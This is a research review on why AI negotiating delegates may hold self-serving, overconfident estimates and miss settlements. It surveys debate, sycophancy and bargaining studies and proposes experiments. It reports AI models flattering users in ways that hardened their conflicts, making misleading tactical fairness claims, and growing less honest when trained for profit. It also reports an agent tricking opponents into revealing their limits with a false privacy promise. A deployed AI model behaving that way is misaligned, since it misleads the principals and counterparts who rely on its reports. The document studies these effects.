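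Scores from many cases can also show whose estimates are wrong. The gap alone isn't enough, because estimates of 54 and 46 are 8 apart whether the true average is 46, 50 or 54.

Varying the instructions can also help. If the gap falls from 8 to 1 when the delegates are told that only accuracy counts, most of it was probably advocacy. If it stays at 8, it becomes more likely that the framing changed their judgment, although a model might also stay in character despite the instruction. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a better estimate, because a model could close it by answering 50 in every case, much as the reminder to be neutral may have pushed Spamann's students towards even odds. Scoring the estimates would reveal this if the test included cases with very different expected awards.

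A delegate's optimism is harder to explain as a performance if it shows in a private choice where exaggeration would cost the principal money. A researcher could offer the plaintiff's delegate a fixed payment of 52 in place of whatever the judge awards, with no legal fees either way and no opponent involved. A loyal delegate should accept if it expects an award of 50, even if it has just demanded 70 from the other side, and refuse if it really expects 54.

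Repeating the offer with different amounts would show where the plaintiff's delegate switches from refusing to accepting. The defendant's delegate would choose between paying a fixed amount and paying the award. The difference between their switching points would measure the prediction gap using their decisions instead of their statements. Caution would lower the plaintiff's switching point and raise the defendant's, which could hide a real bias. Both delegates would therefore need an instruction to consider only the average amount of money.

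## How confidence grows as a delegate argues and reports back

A delegate's private estimate can drift during the talks even if it starts out close to neutral. After ten exchanges, the text the delegate works from includes ten of its own arguments as well as the principal's brief. If the delegate treats those arguments as evidence, it will become more confident in its case even when it has learned nothing new.

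A delegate can also have good reasons to change its estimate based on what it learns from the other side. But a careful forecaster shouldn't expect its estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose the plaintiff's delegate estimates the award at 50 and is about to hear the defendant's evidence, which is equally likely to be weak or strong. If weak evidence would raise the estimate to 60, strong evidence should lower it to 40, so the average over many cases stays at 50. If plaintiffs' delegates end up 10 higher on average, either their first estimates were too low or their final ones are too high.

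### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) looked for a rise in confidence as language models debated each other. Ten models argued assigned sides of policy questions over three rounds. After each round, each model privately bet on its own chance of winning, from 0 to 100. They ran 60 debates in each of four conditions.

When different models debated each other, the average bet rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Only one side can win, so the two true chances must add up to 100%. Two bets of 75% or more add up to at least 150%, so at least one of them is too high by at least 25 points. Comparing the bets therefore exposes overconfidence without anyone having to decide who won.

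A model might reasonably bet on itself if it thought its opponent was weaker. Prasad and Nguyen therefore also had models debate copies of themselves, and the average bet still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another condition, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and the bets began at 50% but rose to 57.1%. The starting figure suggests that the models understood the scale, so the rise is unlikely to come from using numbers loosely. Bets also rose in the fourth condition, where the two copies could see each other's bets.

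If delegates in a lawsuit behaved in the same way, even the smallest of these increases could prevent a settlement. In the running example, 100 is at stake and joint legal fees are 10. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 57.1%, the plaintiff expects an award of 57.1 and the defendant expects 42.9. The prediction gap is 14.2, more than the fees they would save by settling. At 83.3% each, the gap is 66.6, and the two sides would have room to settle only if a trial cost them a combined two-thirds of the claim.

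Human debaters overrate themselves too. Prasad and Nguyen give 65% as the comparable figure for people, so the models' opening bets were only somewhat worse. The models' growing confidence may set them apart more. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people lowered their estimates of their performance after finishing a task, while chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. But people don't always become more modest, and the competition debaters whom Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied also persuaded themselves of their assigned positions.

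All ten models predate mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with 2026 models. It is also unclear how much the bets reflected anything the models would otherwise have acted on. Prasad and Nguyen found that a model's reasoning in its private notes did not always match its bet.

### How far a debate resembles a negotiation

A debater can't settle, and because its only aim is to beat the other side, it gains nothing by admitting a weakness. A delegate can make concessions, and to choose good ones it has to think about what the other side would accept. That might keep its confidence in check, although the debates can't show whether it does.

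In the bicycle sale, both sides can also be right to expect a good result. At a price of $215, each is $15 better off than without a deal. Two delegates who are each 75% sure of beating their principal's alternative may therefore both have judged well. But if each is 75% sure of getting more than half of the $30, they have the same problem as the debaters, because only one of them can. To repeat the experiment with bargaining, a researcher has to ask about something with a single answer, such as the final price or a judge's award.

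The debate result is most relevant to lawsuits, because a trial is also a contest that one side loses, and its expected result determines both sides' reservation points. But a debater's arguments help decide the debate, so it learns something about its chances by writing a good speech. In a case like the motorcycle experiment, the judge has already set the award and nothing the delegate writes to the other side can change it, so writing a good argument gives the delegate no reason to become more confident.

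### Confidence in one's own words

Models may judge a claim more likely to be correct when it appears in their own text, which could explain why writing an argument would make them surer of it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six open-weight models a multiple-choice question and one of its four answers, then asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared sometimes in the model's own earlier message and sometimes in the user's.

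The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the difference came from the label alone rather than from any hidden reasons the model had for choosing that answer.

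The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but it totaled between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. This is the same contradiction as the debaters', but within a single model. Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, because a model that simply agreed with its user would be more confident in the user's answers. The questions had factual answers, however, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to matters of judgment, such as a fair price.

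Models do not always become more confident when they can see their own earlier text. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026), three newer models answered a question and then responded to four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain their reasoning. Harshavardhan had predicted that their confidence would rise, but it fell by about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. On open-ended questions, Claude's confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. Each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, so the test could easily have missed a moderate increase. Still, the result gives some reason to think that the debaters grew more confident because they had a side to defend, and not merely because the conversation got longer.

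*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports similar results from debates in which two models argued about cause and effect and were free to change their answers. A model that was persuaded often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a first speaker that had started with more than 90% confidence in a wrong answer. So argument can move a model away from its first view as well as entrench it. A delegate doesn't have the same freedom, because it has to keep arguing for its principal whatever it concludes about the case.

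Asking a delegate how sure it is may not help a principal much in catching the problem. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models' confidence in the second round of a debate correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first round, but only at 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those given with 60–70% confidence. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a Ministral model debating hard arithmetic problems reported 98% confidence on average and got 14% of them right. The models in both studies were working together to find the correct answer and had no client to please.

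### How long reading and long conversations change a model's answers

A delegate's context includes its own arguments, whatever the other side sends, and possibly years of the principal's emails and reports. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such material in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model for its view, gave it a task, and then asked again.

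In some tests, the model discussed a moral dilemma or a safety question with another model for up to ten rounds, either in a debate or with one trying to persuade the other. In other tests, the model read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, or researched a political topic online, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers measured behaviour separately by giving the model a task in which each action implied a view, as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view about meat.

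| What the model did between the two questions | GPT-5: changed its stated view | GPT-5: changed its behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4: changed its stated view | Claude Sonnet 4: changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debated another model | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Heard factual arguments from a model trying to persuade it | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Read long political texts | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
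| Did online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Geng and colleagues found that debating models moved towards their opponents' positions. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's agreement with a statement moved an average of 29 points away from its original position. This does not necessarily contradict Prasad and Nguyen, who measured whether debaters expected to win, because a debater can come to think that the other side has a point and still expect to win. The shift may also be somewhat smaller than it looks, since Geng and colleagues selected safety questions on which the two models had initially disagreed. Some of those disagreements were probably accidents of a single run and would have shrunk if the researchers had asked again.

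For a principal, the danger in these results is that the other side could persuade the delegate. Stated views mostly changed in the early rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. After ten rounds, a delegate could therefore be conceding more than it did at the start, even if it still gives its principal the same private estimate.

The reading test is closer to what happens when a principal hands over its files. The models' stated views consistently moved in the political direction of what they had read. Grok 4 was the most affected, changing 27.2% of its answers overall. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the complete conservative texts, and also in 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out. The researchers conclude that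 the general slant of the material mattered more than any particular fact. If so, a delegate that has read a company's correspondence could absorb the company's view of a dispute from documents that never mention it.

### What the principal hears

The delegate's confidence also reaches the principal, who often has no other account of how the talks are going. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges who heard from only one advocate. Their confidence rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. In one version of the experiment with an advocate for each side, judges' confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and they became more accurate.

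Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice also makes people more stubborn in a quarrel. In their most realistic experiment, which first appeared in October 2025, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half of them got a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half got one instructed to treat them as the opposite.

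People who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects grew to 62% and 28% when participants imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had been agreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

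The experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement hardening people's views and how much from criticism softening them. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Similarly, a seller who complains to their delegate about the buyer and gets back a plain summary of the latest offer may take the summary as agreement.

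Participants didn't seem to notice the slant. They described the agreeable version as objective and fair, rated its answers as better, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A principal choosing between two delegates may therefore prefer the one that harms the principal's judgment more.

Lawyers report something similar. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that clients who consult AI arrive with unrealistic expectations, which makes cases harder to settle. One lawyer in ABA Journal's *Are more clients turning to artificial intelligence for legal advice?* said that ChatGPT tells clients, "You got a killer case". These are anecdotes from lawyers, who now compete with AI to give advice, and clients had inflated hopes long before chatbots. But the use of AI in legal disputes is spreading. MIT Technology Review's *How courts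 are coping with a flood of AI generated lawsuits* (2026) describes a study of 1,600 court documents in which the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

### A harder brief in return

The last step, in which a principal whose position has hardened influences the delegate in turn, is an inference. Cheng and colleagues measured apologies, and none of these studies let a principal revise a delegate's instructions during a negotiation.

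The plaintiff in the lawsuit might at first accept anything above 45. Its delegate then reports that the defendant has offered 48, that the offer ignores the best evidence, and that the case is strong. The plaintiff, now offended as well as hopeful, replies that it will take nothing under 56. A neutral defendant will pay at most 55, so the new instruction rules out a deal, and the delegate has to obey it even if its own estimate is still 50.

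The delegate's estimate may rise further when the principal repeats its argument back to it. Suppose that one argument raises the delegate's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the delegate passes it on. The principal replies, "We clearly have the stronger case." If the delegate treats this as a second, independent argument of the same strength, its estimate rises to 69%, although nobody has learned anything new. The delegate may also weigh the argument differently because it now appears in the principal's message. The models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test would give it less weight than their own text, but a sycophantic model might give it more.

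Whether such a loop keeps growing or levels off depends on how much of each increase the next exchange adds. If the plaintiff's delegate starts with a slant of 6 and each exchange with the principal adds half of the latest increase, the slant grows to 9, then 10.5, and levels off at 12. Against a neutral defendant, the case can settle only while the slant is 10 or less, so the bias is harmless at first but prevents a deal after two exchanges. If each exchange added only a quarter of the latest increase, the slant would level off at 8 and the case could still settle.

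Nobody has measured that fraction, and it could be close to zero. Principals may also soften, for example because legal fees are mounting or they want the dispute to end. The loop can't start if a seller sets a limit of $200 and hears nothing until the bicycle is sold. The risk is greater in a long dispute, where the principal reads and answers the delegate's account of every offer.

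## Whether AI negotiators miss deals, and for what reasons

An AI negotiator's biased private estimate loses its principal a deal only if the negotiator acts on it. AI negotiators do miss deals that would have benefited everyone, but most of the misses in published experiments have simpler explanations than a biased view of what is fair. In other experiments, the negotiators settle almost every time, sometimes on worse terms than they could have had.

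### Good plans that nobody put to a vote

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each with instructions to get the highest payoff for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the single plan that went to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, each group received a fallback payoff. These were the payoffs in one game:

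| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan the second group requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The requesting group would have lost 9 points, so its representative voted no and everyone got the fallback. Either compromise would have left all three groups better off.

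Ali ran 60 games like this one, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. The copy without these counts reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 6 of the 60 games, compared with 31 for the copy that had them.

Biased judgments of fairness don't explain this well. The payoffs were plain numbers, so the representatives had no award to predict and no conflicting evidence to weigh. The voters also rejected offers only when their own group would lose. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, including 16 that favoured the proposer over the group that had made the request. If they had held out for terms they considered fair, they would probably have rejected some of those.

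The proposer searched poorly for a plan that everyone would accept. Two of the four plans in each game benefited all three groups, so a random choice would have found such a plan half the time, but the proposer without the counts did so only 10% of the time. It seems to have proposed its own group's best plan without working out how the others would vote. This is self-centred, but the proposer needed to check each plan from the other groups' positions, and a more neutral idea of fairness wouldn't fix that.

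Even with the counts, the proposer did only about as well as chance, and it may just have picked any plan marked with a three. The main result also comes from one fairly small model, so stronger models may not need the help.

People also miss deals that would benefit both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, an AI go-between offered a revised deal to pairs who had already agreed on the sale of a web domain, and they adopted it 87% of the time. But a poor search for better deals matters less in a dispute over a single sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

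### Conceding too much

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over only the price of cheap goods, such as a bag of rice, for up to six rounds. Both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. There was always a range of prices that both sides could accept, and the five models made a deal in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations.

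In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation points, while the other knew only its own and the range its opponent's fell in. With all five models, the better-informed side got the worse price, although game theory suggests it should get the better one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the less-informed side captured 70% of the gain from trade as the buyer and 68% as the seller.

The researchers traced this to the offers. Uninformed negotiators opened with a price beyond the other side's limit about two-thirds of the time. Informed negotiators opened more moderately and then conceded more. Being uninformed therefore helped because the other side gave way, which is also why a slanted delegate does well against a neutral one in the lawsuit example.

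The AI negotiators' public claims about fairness were often tactical. In one negotiation over rice, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. A researcher who had only the transcript might wrongly conclude that the seller's private estimate of a fair price was biased.

Other studies also suggest that AI negotiators can be too soft, or at least easy to exploit. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues found that a rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a summary of research on shopping agents by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that agents with high budgets accept as soon as the price falls within the budget, and that their users pay 10% more on average for the same products. But it also reports that some buyers'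 agents, especially weaker ones with low budgets, fail in the opposite way, pressing for a discount after the seller has stated its minimum until the talks deadlock.

Training could be one reason AI negotiators are soft. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to answer survey questions as particular kinds of people would. The answers leaned slightly towards the kinder or more socially approved option. Instruction training increased this lean in Qwen2.5 models at four of the five sizes tested. When the researchers rewrote the personas to be selfish and tolerant of harm, three models still gave answers at least as prosocial and harm-averse as the human average.

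A model with that limitation might struggle to play a hard bargainer. But imitating survey respondents is very different from negotiating, and the average lean was small, so this is only weak evidence about why delegates concede.

Softness can also hide a biased estimate. In the lawsuit example, estimates of 56 and 44 led to limits of 51 and 49, which ruled out a deal. If each delegate concedes 3 more than its estimate justifies, the limits become 48 and 52, and the case settles. Both estimates are still wrong, and both delegates would mislead a principal who asked what the case was worth. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that delegates are unbiased.

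If developers train delegates to concede less without correcting their biased estimates, a bias that concessions had hidden could start to cause impasses. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its profit, it got better deals but became less honest. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the pair's total gains were smaller than the untrained model's.

### When each side knows the other's limit

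In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues varied what ten models knew about each other. In one test, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item. In one version, they knew only that some price would benefit both of them, and in another they knew both reservation points.

When the researchers removed private information, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 70% to 93% for GPT-5.1 with a limit of four messages, and from 80% to 100% for Grok 4.7 with a limit of six. Private information therefore seems to have caused most of these impasses.

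The extra deals came with a much less even division of the gains. The researchers scored each deal as follows:

score = 4 × buyer's share of the gain × seller's share of the gain

On a scale where an even split scores 1, GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, the score for a split of about 94% to 6%. When there was time for only one offer, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain on average if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. These averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, but they show the model can accept terms that leave it almost nothing.

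Many people would refuse such terms. When asked whether particular shares were acceptable, the recent models that Han and colleagues tested also rejected many reasonable ones. A model's stated standard of fairness may therefore have little influence on what it accepts when told to maximize its own gain. If so, a biased idea of fairness would cause fewer impasses among AI negotiators than among people, though a biased forecast of a judge's award could still cause them.

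In another test, more information prevented deals. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. When they knew everyone's exact limits instead of only how those limits ranked, Claude Opus 5.5's realized gains fell from 95% of the maximum to 64%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97% to 62%. Sellers asked for more and, with nine of the ten models, buyers offered less.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 90 and a seller would accept 30. If the seller asks for 80 and the buyer offers 40, they make no deal and miss a joint gain of 60, although neither has misjudged what the item is worth or what would be fair. Each tried to take most of the gain and had no second round in which to compromise. The losses were largest in markets where every worthwhile trade offered a large gain.

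In one exchange over several goods, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the model's own share of the gain from 27% to 93%. The other side objected, and the two sides reached a more even deal. The description could reflect a self-serving judgment, a tactic or an arithmetic mistake. Asking the model in private which offer was more balanced might have helped to distinguish these explanations.

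Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found that models' payoffs differed depending on whether they were buying or selling. They used NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models, and did not report impasse rates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played against itself, the seller did better unless the contract zone was very wide. The researchers suggest that Gemini values the item more highly when selling it, which would be close to role-induced bias.

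A simpler explanation is that the seller always spoke first. The final price closely followed the opening offer, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, so sellers may have gained from going first. The opening prices also clustered around round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost the seller. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to let the buyer open half of the negotiations and ask both sides for a private estimate.

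### A friendly market and a set of disputes

In Project Deal, 69 employees of Anthropic told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. AI delegates then traded for them without checking back. The delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Items that sold in both versions went for $3.64 more when Opus was the seller, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

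The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A principal would probably find it even harder to notice that a delegate's bias had lost a deal, because there would be no purchase or price to look at.

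Anthropic found that telling an AI negotiator to bargain aggressively didn't significantly change the chance of a sale. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect on sale prices.

These results are weak evidence about disputes. A seller in the marketplace could wait for another buyer, and a buyer could spend the money on something else, whereas a plaintiff can't choose a different defendant. The delegates also had no conflicting testimony to interpret and no judge's decision to predict. The participants were colleagues who volunteered and each received $100 to spend. One wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Most of the 500 or so listed items went unsold, but nobody may have wanted them at a price the owner would accept, so the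 unsold items don't show that negotiations failed.

Bargaining style mattered much more in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), which used a DeepSeek model to simulate mediation in 330 real disputes. With default instructions, 82% of the mediations succeeded. The rate fell to 29% when one party adopted a competitive strategy and to 11% when all parties did. The presence of a mediator, the choice of model and the wording of the instructions could explain some of the difference from Project Deal.

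The competitive strategy shows that tactics alone can make a negotiation fail, because it was an instruction about how to behave and added no new evidence about the case. Biased estimates might explain some of the 18% of mediations that failed in the default setting, but confirming that would require measuring what each party privately expected, as well as the success rate.

### Whether outcomes reflect the person who wrote the brief

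In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether differences between people carry over to the AI agents that negotiate for them. Participants wrote instructions for an AI buyer and an AI seller of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant's bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won, so personal tastes should not have mattered.

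The results varied at least as much when AI delegates negotiated as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the delegates had no access to them. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63%. The results clustered at an even split and at zero, which both sides received if they reached no deal.

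A principal's traits can affect the bargaining through the brief, even if the principal doesn't describe them. Some traits had the opposite effect from when people negotiated in person, so a stubborn principal won't necessarily have a stubborn delegate. The experiment is also weak evidence about self-serving bias, because participants wrote instructions for both sides and had no reason to believe in either. A version closer to a lawsuit would assign each person to one side of a disputed case and have them write only that side's brief.

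*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators that all ran on GPT-4o mini. In about 120,000 negotiations, negotiators with warmer instructions reached deals more often but claimed less value in each deal. Those with more dominant instructions claimed more value. The researchers scored the warmth of the instructions, not of the people who wrote them, so this result doesn't show that warm people produce warm negotiators.

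The competition does provide a clear case of an AI negotiator missing deals because of its manner. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other AI negotiators routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. A delegate could lose deals this way even if its private estimate were perfect.

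### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody seems to have run the full design of the motorcycle experiments on AI delegates, with randomly assigned sides, a private estimate scored against a known answer, and then bargaining. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) notes that AI agents in existing negotiation benchmarks either bargain for themselves or represent a user who exists only as a prewritten description. Among tests with a more realistic principal, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* scores loyalty and the handling of secrets, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares delegates' bargaining with game theory's predictions, but neither measure shows a delegate's private estimate.

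The cases must be new to the models. Changing the names and amounts in the motorcycle case would not be enough, because a model could still recognize the plot. The researcher could write 60 disputes, each over a single sum of money, and keep them off the internet until the test is over. A panel of judges with no side would read each file, and their average award would serve as the correct answer. These averages should vary widely between cases.

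The researcher could model the disputes on the buyer-seller quarrel in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), in which about one in five human negotiations ended in an impasse. That scenario is public, so the researcher would need to keep its structure but invent new facts.

Two copies of the same model, one for each side, would read each file and privately estimate the panel's award before the bargaining. Writing down an estimate may change how a person bargains afterwards, but with a model, the researcher can ask one copy for the estimate and have an identical copy that was not asked for one do the bargaining. Each estimate should be an average over perhaps 20 copies.

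Researchers should ask the question through the developer's instructions, not in a message that could be from the other side. One successful entry in the MIT competition tricked opponents into revealing their limits by promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". A delegate trained to resist that trick might also distrust a researcher's promise of privacy and give a tactical answer.

The delegates would then bargain under the rules of the motorcycle experiments, and the panel's award would decide the case if they didn't settle. Offers are simultaneous, so neither side has the advantage of going first, and six rounds leave time to move from an ambitious first offer. Both delegates would be told to maximize the average amount of money their principal ends up with.

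The researcher could also control the estimates directly. In some runs, the brief would include an appraiser's forecast of the award and tell the delegate to rely on it. These are the results to expect in a case with a neutral estimate of 50 and joint legal fees of 10, if biased estimates are the main cause of impasse:

| Version of the experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Each delegate learns its side before reading the file | Wide prediction gap, many impasses |
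| Each delegate learns its side after reading the file | Narrower gap, fewer impasses |
| Both briefs forecast an award of 50 | Few impasses |
| The plaintiff's brief forecasts 56 and the defendant's forecasts 44 | Many impasses |
| A known payment of 50 replaces the award | Few impasses |

If many talks still fail when both briefs forecast 50, the more likely causes are hard tactics, an abrasive tone or overconfidence about winning concessions. If the forecasts of 56 and 44 cause no impasses, the delegates are probably conceding despite what they expect from a trial. Learning which side it represents only after reading the file may have less effect on a model than on a person, because a model can reread the whole file when it answers.

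Varying the legal fees would also test whether the prediction gap causes impasses. A gap of 8 should prevent a deal when the joint fees are 4, but not when they are 10 or 20. If impasses are equally common at all three fee levels, the gap is probably not causing them.

The number of negotiations a study needs depends on how often delegates fail to settle. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in impasses from 6% to 17%, half the effect in the 1995 experiment, a researcher would need about 130 negotiations in each version. If delegates settle as readily as those of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the rise might be from 2% to 5%, which would take about 590 in each version. Running each of the 60 cases ten times per version would supply 600, but runs of the same case tend to turn out alike, so adding new cases would help more than repeating old ones.

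## Ways of reducing the bias before bargaining starts

If biased private estimates do cause delegates to lose deals, the easiest time to correct them is before the first offer, when neither side has committed to a demand. Psychologists and economists began testing ways to do this with human bargainers in the 1990s. AI researchers have recently tried similar methods on language models, mostly to reduce sycophancy and other biases in answers to single questions.

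### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, having negotiators list the weaknesses in their own case, on the 49 pairs of business students who bargained over the motorcycle case for course grades. In 23 pairs, both students read the file, received a short note, and made the list before predicting the judge's award. The other 26 pairs made no list.

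| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached an impasse | 35% | 4% |
| Prediction gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average rounds to settle (an impasse counts as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages represent nine impasses without the list and one with it. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but one more impasse among the list-makers would have doubled their rate. With so few pairs, the list-makers' true prediction gap could plausibly be from about −$8,000 to $17,000, so the list may have removed the bias or only reduced it.

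The list seems to have done more than move the average estimate. Among pairs without a list, those who disagreed more about the award took longer to settle, but this relationship disappeared among list-makers. The published standard errors imply that the gaps between the two sides' predictions varied more among list-makers, with a standard deviation of about $29,000 compared with $20,000. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the plaintiff would still have predicted at least $30,000 more than the defendant in about 19% of the list-making pairs, compared with 34% of the others. Yet only one list-making pair failed to settle. Perhaps people who had just written down why they might lose trusted their own estimates less, and gave way even when the two estimates were far apart.

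The note that came with the list makes the result harder to interpret. It warned plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and defendants that judges often award more. A student could have acted on that warning without thinking about any particular weakness. Telling people about the bias had no effect in earlier research, so the list is the likelier cause. But Babcock and colleagues did not test the note by itself.

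The hint could do harm when given to a delegate. Suppose the plaintiff's and defendant's delegates both start with an unbiased estimate of 50, and the hint moves them to 46 and 54 respectively. The prediction gap is then −8, so the case settles easily. But the plaintiff's delegate would undervalue the claim when its principal asks whether to sue, and the defendant's would advise setting aside too much money. Developers who use this remedy should ask the delegate for the weaknesses in its principal's case and leave out the hint.

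Stark and Milyavsky gave a similar prompt to half of their 468 law students, who were acting as counsel for one side. The prompt reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award, even among those with a high need for closure, but it did not remove the bias in their views of a fair settlement. In a lawsuit the prediction matters more, because it largely determines what each side will accept. The bicycle sale has no judge's ruling to predict, so the list could only correct the seller's idea of a fair price, and this study suggests that it might not.

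The remedy also failed when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried it on practising lawyers with real cases. The researchers suggested that lawyers resist it because they have "a more profound investment in the outcome". A delegate has no such investment, so it might respond more like the students. But the lawyers may also have known their cases so well that they learned nothing new from a list of weaknesses.

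No published experiment seems to have had AI delegates list the weaknesses in their case before bargaining. A language model may produce five weaknesses for any case, however strong, because it was told to. The list could then pull every estimate towards even odds, as Spamann's reminder to be neutral may have done with law students' estimates.

It also matters where the model writes its list of weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues' students kept their lists private, so they had no reason to hold back. A delegate that can see its list while bargaining might reveal a weakness to the other side. A separate copy of the model could write the list and pass on only the resulting estimate. But if the list works partly by making a negotiator less sure, the delegate might miss some of the benefit.

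### Warnings and instructions to be neutral

Warning people about the bias doesn't reduce it. Babcock and colleagues report that when they told disputants about the bias, neither its size nor the settlement rate changed. The participants expected their counterparts to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Stark and Milyavsky cite similar failures, including an experiment in which people told to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially remained as biased as before.

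Warning negotiators about self-serving bias might make a dispute worse by giving them another reason to dismiss a reasonable offer, since people already overestimate how biased their opponents are. Temple Law School describes a study in which participants represented either an employee accused of wrongdoing or the employer. Each side viewed the evidence in its own favor and overestimated how unfavorably the opposing advocate would view its case. The researchers worry that people escalate a conflict when they think the other side isn't objective.

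Longer training may work where a warning does not. *Debiasing Decisions* reports medium to large effects from a single session with a computer game or an instructional video. The training reduced biases including the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in others but not in oneself. It also covered confirmation bias and anchoring, but not self-serving judgments in a dispute.

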